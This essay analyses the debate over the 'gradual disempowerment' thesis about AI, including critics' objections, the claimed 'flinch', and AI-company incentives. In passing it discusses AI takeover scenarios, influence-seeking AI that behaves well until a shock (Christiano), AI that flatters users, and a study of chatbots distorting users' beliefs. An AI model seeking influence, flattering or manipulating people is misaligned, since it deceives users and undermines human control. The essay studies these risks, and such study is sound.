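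Greenblatt replies that a sufficiently aligned AI will help to align the next one, so the cost should become negligible. That could happen, but nobody has yet built an AI whose loyalty its owner can check cheaply, so his claim needs more support than Krueger's claim that the cost will persist.

One commenter tried to argue for Krueger's conclusion without assuming any cost of alignment, by comparing two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends $5,000 on a human and $5,000 on five AI workers, while its competitor employs ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the second company. The comparison shows why people lose jobs, but humans can still own both companies, and as Greenblatt put it, what matters is who gets to spend the profits.

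### The king's revenue

Tom Davidson challenged Kulveit in the same way about the state. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he finds it hard to see how the dozens of people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if AI is aligned. Truthful superintelligent assistants would warn them that their actions were leading to catastrophe, and a group that small should be able to coordinate.

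Kulveit answered that someone can hold formal power without real power. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say over the taxes and could spend the money. Today the authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no real say over them or how the money is spent.

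Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the state itself, officials will end up approving decisions that they no longer make. If it serves a particular person, such as the US president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and the citizens would fight. There may be options between these two, since civil servants already answer to ministers, courts and auditors at once, and a government could try to build AI that does the same.

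Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice an AI slipping out of their control and adjust its goals, and why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting citizens. One of the paper's authors had sketched a possible answer in the thread with Greenblatt. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and factions struggle over the document that sets its aims. Some want it to care about world peace and others about domestic interests, so its instructions are muddled. It ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside that structure is permanently marginalized. This scenario explains how the formal goals could get lost, but not why the winning faction would lose power too.

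A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the royal analogy itself, arguing that English kings didn't lose power through subtle drift. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to these kings. The equivalent would be AIs violently taking over some countries while the others surrendered, which is much closer to the traditional story of AI takeover. The commenter's history is largely right. Kulveit's point that a title can outlast its power still stands, but he loses his best example of that power slipping away quietly.

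Duvenaud has a better example, quoted by Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. The English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly had no part in the giant new source of wealth that grew up. No one had to kill them for this to happen. However, their loss was relative and the new wealth went to other humans, so the example fits power concentration at least as well as it fits the disempowerment of everyone.

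### What "aligned" has to mean

Davidson thinks all humans could lose power even if technical alignment is solved, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. One of the paper's authors objected that this comparison set the bar too high, since a risk only needs to be plausible enough to deserve attention. The objection is fair, because someone who gave misalignment a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would still, by Davidson's ratio, give this outcome a 2% chance.

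Davidson tested his view by building the strongest case he could for the thesis. His scenario starts with AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned. About twenty leading companies compete, and anyone who wants to keep up has to use AIs that divert more than 99% of their output to worthless ends. People adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable.

He then tried to make the case assuming alignment is solved. Companies could build truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery and truthful AI makes the companies look bad, so they stop offering it. They deceive themselves about having done so, and eventually even their own staff have no truthful AI to consult. Governments likewise want AI that justifies their competitive behaviour. When catastrophe approaches, no AI warns anyone. A few people who insist on the truth can still copy their rivals' strategies, but they own less than 1% of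 the world's wealth and would lose a vote on the world's future.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubted that the risk was large, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, this honesty may well carry over to other subjects, and employees have strong reasons to want the truth. His story has the same weak point that Byrnes had found in Greenblatt's, which is that people may not want the advice that would save them.

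The two sides often talk past each other because they mean different things by "aligned". Under a modest standard Kulveit proposed, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. An AI that flatters its user because the user likes flattery could meet this standard. By that standard, he says, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require misaligned AI. He grants that they do if "aligned" means that AI carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

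This clears up much of the dispute. On the ambitious meaning, "aligned AI will solve it" is true almost by definition, but that doesn't establish whether companies and governments will build such AI. Disagreement remains on the modest meaning, because Davidson told Kulveit that even AI meeting that standard would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Duvenaud now partly agrees with the critics. He suggests that the problem may be a subset or extension of alignment, and agrees that AIs aligned to one person or organisation will at some point start working on it.

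### Waiting until the problem appears

Davidson's most practical argument for delegation is about timing. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will be trying hard to make it succeed. Gradual disempowerment would happen in the open. People would understand it better once it had begun, they would have powerful AI to help them, and they would all have a reason to act if they all stood to lose. Meanwhile, he expects millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans, to be improving alignment. He concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

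If the thesis is right, though, people lose wages, political influence and the power to strike while they are learning what is wrong, so they may be least able to respond when they understand the problem best. Duvenaud adds in the 80,000 Hours interview that seeing a disaster coming is often not enough to prevent it. For example, people may see a world war brewing, and their efforts to avert it can make it more likely.

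He also doubts that the process would stay gradual. He thinks the most likely path is a slow loss of influence until machines do much of the military's work, followed by a coup or some other rapid seizure of power. Kulveit's post likewise warns that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. If so, citizens are best able to prevent the coup during the years of slow decline, and a plan to wait for clearer evidence would let those years pass.

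## Why people avoid the argument: Kulveit's explanation and its rivals

Kulveit uses the term *flinch* for what happens when people follow the argument for a while and then their attention drifts to a more familiar kind of AI risk, without their ever saying that something in the argument is wrong. People who reply that the state will redistribute, or that aligned AI will sort things out, have at least given an answer.

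Disagreement, confusion and lack of time can all look much like flinching. But someone who disagrees can name a claim they reject, and someone who never understood the argument can't be avoiding it. A person who is short of time drops the whole subject, while a person who flinches keeps talking about AI but switches to a different risk. Kulveit says flinching happens even with very smart people who are perfectly capable of understanding the argument, and perhaps especially with them.

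### Massages and multipolar scenarios

In one form of the flinch, a researcher agrees that AI could make people matter less to the economy but doesn't engage with what this implies for the state and for culture. Instead, the researcher wants to discuss details of the economic model, such as whether machines will outcompete humans at everything, including massages.

That is a better question than Kulveit allows. If customers insist on human masseurs, nurses and priests, the economy still needs people, which somewhat weakens the argument's third claim. But the state may still depend very little on these workers. If their jobs make up 5% of the economy and the government taxes everything at the same rate, it gets 95% of its revenue from machines and has much less reason to care what the workers think. So the question is reasonable to ask first, and is a flinch only if the researcher never moves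 on to others.

In the other form, the listener treats the thesis as a story they already know. One such story is the "multipolar scenario", in which several AI systems or groups hold power and none can dominate the rest. Another is Paul Christiano's account of influence-seeking patterns in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He suggests that training may produce AI systems that seek influence because doing so helps them score well. These systems would behave usefully until some shock, and then many of them would fail together.

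Neither story is the same as gradual disempowerment. In a multipolar world, humans might control all of the powers or none of them. Christiano's patterns require AI that has learned to seek influence, while Kulveit's clerks lose their jobs to software that does exactly what the firm wants, so even a perfect detector for influence-seeking AI wouldn't help them. Still, people understand new arguments partly by comparing them with old ones, and the comparison does harm only when it hides an important difference.

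### What the commenters thought was going on

The reader who accused Kulveit of psychoanalysing people cited their own reaction as an example. They had read the executive summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped. They thought that power would probably be more concentrated than the paper assumes, that AI would improve faster, and that aligning it to any goal at all would be hard. They held these views weakly, and claimed only that ordinary differences in outlook are enough to explain why people don't engage with the argument.

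Kulveit replies that he was describing how people engage with the argument, not why they ignore it. That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone who expects a sudden AI takeover within a few years has a good reason to steer the conversation toward sudden takeovers, and Kulveit grants that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first.

Another commenter argued that researchers see far more material than they can evaluate, and that they quickly dismiss new grand theories about AI and civilisation because they see many and most are bad. The commenter predicted that making the arguments 50% better would attract few extra readers, while a recommendation from someone prestigious would attract many. A defender of the paper answered that its introduction takes ten minutes to read and no great effort. The commenter, who knew the authors and much of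 the related work, had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and hadn't found it trivial.

Lack of time can keep supporters quiet too. A third participant admitted to strongly backing many ideas in comment threads and then never mentioning them again. An author who sees only the dismissive critics may think they are the obstacle, even though the people who agree aren't doing anything either. On this view, an author has to show that a risk is plausible and also explain why a particular reader should drop her current work for it.

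The explanation closest to Kulveit's came from a commenter who thought most people turn away because the threat is vague and other threats are more obviously real and easier to start work on. The commenter said this resembles the flinch but is more conscious, and that the people who do it would stand by it. Duvenaud concedes that gradual disempowerment is harder to start work on, calling it "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI that turns on its makers once it is strong enough.

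The commenter's remedy was to write out detailed trajectories. For example, if someone says the state will handle it, the reply would work through what the state might look like in five years. A sceptic in the discussion of the original paper made a similar request. The sceptic said such a story would have to explain how shareholders lose their purchasing power, and why no politician wins by promising to stop if people are starving while the economy builds gold statues to AI gods. Another participant did write a story, but put the chance of anything even roughly like it at 0.1%. Any detailed forecast is unlikely to come true, but a story can still be useful because it gives a sceptic a particular step to attack.

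Another possible explanation is the long record of false alarms about automation. A commenter pointed to a thread in which the writer Maxwell Tabarrok compared fears of human redundancy to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. Earlier machines freed workers for new jobs. Gradual disempowerment assumes that AI could do the new jobs too, but sceptics can reasonably ask for evidence. Someone with this history in mind will naturally want to argue about the economic model, so Kulveit's first kind of flinch may often be ordinary doubt about a premise.

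Kulveit's best evidence came from an alignment researcher who hadn't read the paper but had heard similar arguments a few months earlier. The arguments had seemed important, and the researcher didn't know how to refute them. But the researcher had many ideas for technical alignment and none for this problem, and noticed an impulse to dismiss the problem to justify continuing their current work.

The researcher nevertheless defended carrying on, because the technical work was going well, and suggested that others consider taking up the new problem. "I can do more good elsewhere" may be true even if gradual disempowerment is the largest risk there is. But the researcher noticed an impulse to slip from that judgement to thinking the risk is small. This is close to what Kulveit describes, although the cause here was having nothing useful to do about the problem rather than discomfort with the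 idea.

### Greenblatt's comment as a test case

Kulveit's post gives one public example, the top comment on the paper's LessWrong announcement, in which Ryan Greenblatt argued that people with aligned AI would not let themselves lose power. Kulveit says the comment is "a bit like" rounding the thesis off, though he adds that it is neither his only evidence nor his strongest.

Some of the thread fits Kulveit's explanation. Greenblatt hadn't read the paper in detail, and he answered it by linking to replies that Christiano and another researcher had made to an earlier, similar argument. Kulveit objected that a response to something slightly different might miss the paper's subtler points, and he asked Greenblatt to state his disagreement in the paper's own terms.

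But Greenblatt wrote that he was sceptical and said under what conditions. That is disagreement, which Kulveit's definition of the flinch excludes. Greenblatt also thought there was an important difference between the paper's story and another part of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, in which society keeps getting better at pursuing easily measured goals. When Kulveit and Krueger pressed him, he stayed on the subject through a long exchange.

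Krueger and Duvenaud, two of the paper's authors, disagreed about Greenblatt's comment. Krueger found it "a bit sad" that readers had received it so well, since it consisted of opinions without arguments from someone who hadn't read the paper closely. Greenblatt agreed and downvoted his own comment. Duvenaud said Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address, and that he wanted to encourage this sort of medium-effort engagement from well-informed people. Duvenaud has the better case, because a comment that finds a gap in a long paper is useful even if it was written quickly.

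If a comment can look like a flinch to one author and a useful objection to another, the flinch claim needs a stricter test than recollection. One could ask people who have heard the whole argument to restate it and say which step they doubt. Those who can restate the steps about the state and culture, and can name a doubt, are disagreeing. If the flinch claim is right, a good number will restate the economic step well but not the others, even though they heard all of them equally clearly. The test would also need a comparison with another argument of the same length and novelty. Kulveit compares his listeners' reactions with how well they handle other arguments about existential risk, but they have known many of those arguments for years, so unfamiliarity alone could explain the difference.

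Tom Davidson would pass such a test. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accurately restates the paper's point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that AI would remove this constraint. This is one of the steps people supposedly avoid, yet he calls it a great point and remains unconvinced by the overall argument. Kulveit never claimed that everybody flinches, so one such critic doesn't refute him, but Davidson's response shows that someone can understand the argument without accepting it.

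These explanations don't bear on whether the critics are right. Greenblatt's objection would be just as good if he had written it only to avoid an uncomfortable thought. A person's motives matter only when we rely on their opinion or silence in place of an argument. Suppose 90% of experts who think a risk is small say nothing about it, and so do 80% of those who think it is large, because speaking up would hurt their careers. An expert's silence is then almost no evidence that they think the risk is small. We should also consider motives when relying on advocates' opinions, including Kulveit's, since he leads a research group that stands to gain if people take the problem seriously.

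### Careers, funding and the plans of AI companies

Kulveit suspects that institutions help cause the flinch. He says the leading AI companies were founded on worries about power and the technical risks of AGI, not macroeconomics. They made their plans for a good outcome when influence over the technology seemed to be enough. If gradual disempowerment is a serious risk, it is unclear whether those plans help, so it isn't in a company's interest for its researchers to think about the subject too deeply. Outside the companies, researchers have built careers, funding and professional networks around other ways of thinking about AI risk. He guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously, and notes that it is hard to persuade a grant committee to fund a project spanning several disciplines.

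Kulveit's example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He contrasts the essay's detailed account of progress in biology with its treatment of an economy that no longer needs human work, where Amodei calls for "a broader societal conversation" about how to organise the economy.

The contrast is real, but Amodei's essay has more on this point than Kulveit suggests. Amodei writes that people will stay economically relevant for a while because they can do the parts of a job that AI can't, but that this will eventually stop being true. He expects a universal basic income to be only a small part of the answer. He also imagines an economy in which AI systems give resources to people according to what the AIs think is worth rewarding, based on judgement derived from human values. He admits that all these ideas have many possible problems.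 The economy he imagines supports Kulveit's worry better than any vagueness in the essay does, because AI systems would set the allowance people live on. In his chapter on governance, Amodei also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy.

An honest essay might be specific about cures and vague about the economy, so incentives aren't needed to explain the imbalance in Amodei's. One reason is that Amodei has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience, as he says in the essay. Another, given by a commenter on Kulveit's post, is that people can advance science on purpose but have rarely managed to plan large social changes. As an example, the commenter thought Marx would not have been very happy with the Soviet Union.

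The discussion of the original paper contains better evidence. One participant had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, for details of a good future after AGI, and found that almost nobody had thought much about it. The closest thing to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which barely covered power, the state or what people would do. But someone replied that people at these companies don't think carefully about the distant future in general, and neither does almost anyone else. If so, the neglect is real but has little to do with this particular argument. An anecdote in the comments on Kulveit's post also counts against the incentives account. A senior employee of a large technology company, whose job now depended on AI, had been sending people the paper's website with a message saying, in effect, that we are all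 doomed.

A claim that incentives shaped people's beliefs is easier to check when we know what they believed before they had those incentives. This issue came up in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, in a discussion of the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Someone objected that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, so those views couldn't have come from a wish to justify their jobs. Kulveit replied by citing a comment that one founder, Matthew Barnett, had written two years earlier. Kulveit thought Barnett's prediction had barely changed since then, but his attitude to it had. Comparing someone's views over time is the right kind of evidence, although people also change their minds for good reasons. "Shell Games and Flinches" includes no such comparison for anyone.

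### What the companies have said since

If the incentives were strong, we would expect AI companies to have avoided the subject after February 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, looks like an example. It lists "structural risks", harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault, then sets them aside to focus on misuse and misalignment. However, a paper about technical methods would probably leave out problems that those methods can't fix, whatever the incentives.

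Anthropic has gone further into the subject with *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper its researchers wrote with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand. Anthropic would be unlikely to invite two of the argument's best-known advocates to study the topic if it wanted to avoid it. But the study measures only how a chatbot affects individual users, which a company can fix by training a better chatbot, and not whether governments or employers still need those users.

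Amodei came closer to that question in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month. He argues that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that the social contract may fail if people lose this leverage. This applies Kulveit's point about implicit alignment to the state, and it comes from the head of the company whose vagueness Kulveit had complained about. Amodei's main concern in that passage is a small group of very rich people, so he is describing power concentration more than a world in which no human has power. Even so, it is hard to maintain the strong form of the incentives claim, that people at these companies have too much at stake to think the argument through. A weaker form may still be true, that the companies study the parts of the problem that suit their methods and business. Anyone making that claim would need to specify in advance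 what the companies won't publish, because otherwise it can be adjusted to fit anything they do.

Anthropic addresses another part of the problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its AI, Claude, to behave. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work, so it wants Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, as they might have done.

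Such a refusal helps only when there is a power grab to refuse, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require one. A ministry that lets AI draft a regulation is only delegating a task. But if it does this with every regulation for twenty years, until no official can write or check one, it would be hard to argue that its officials still govern.
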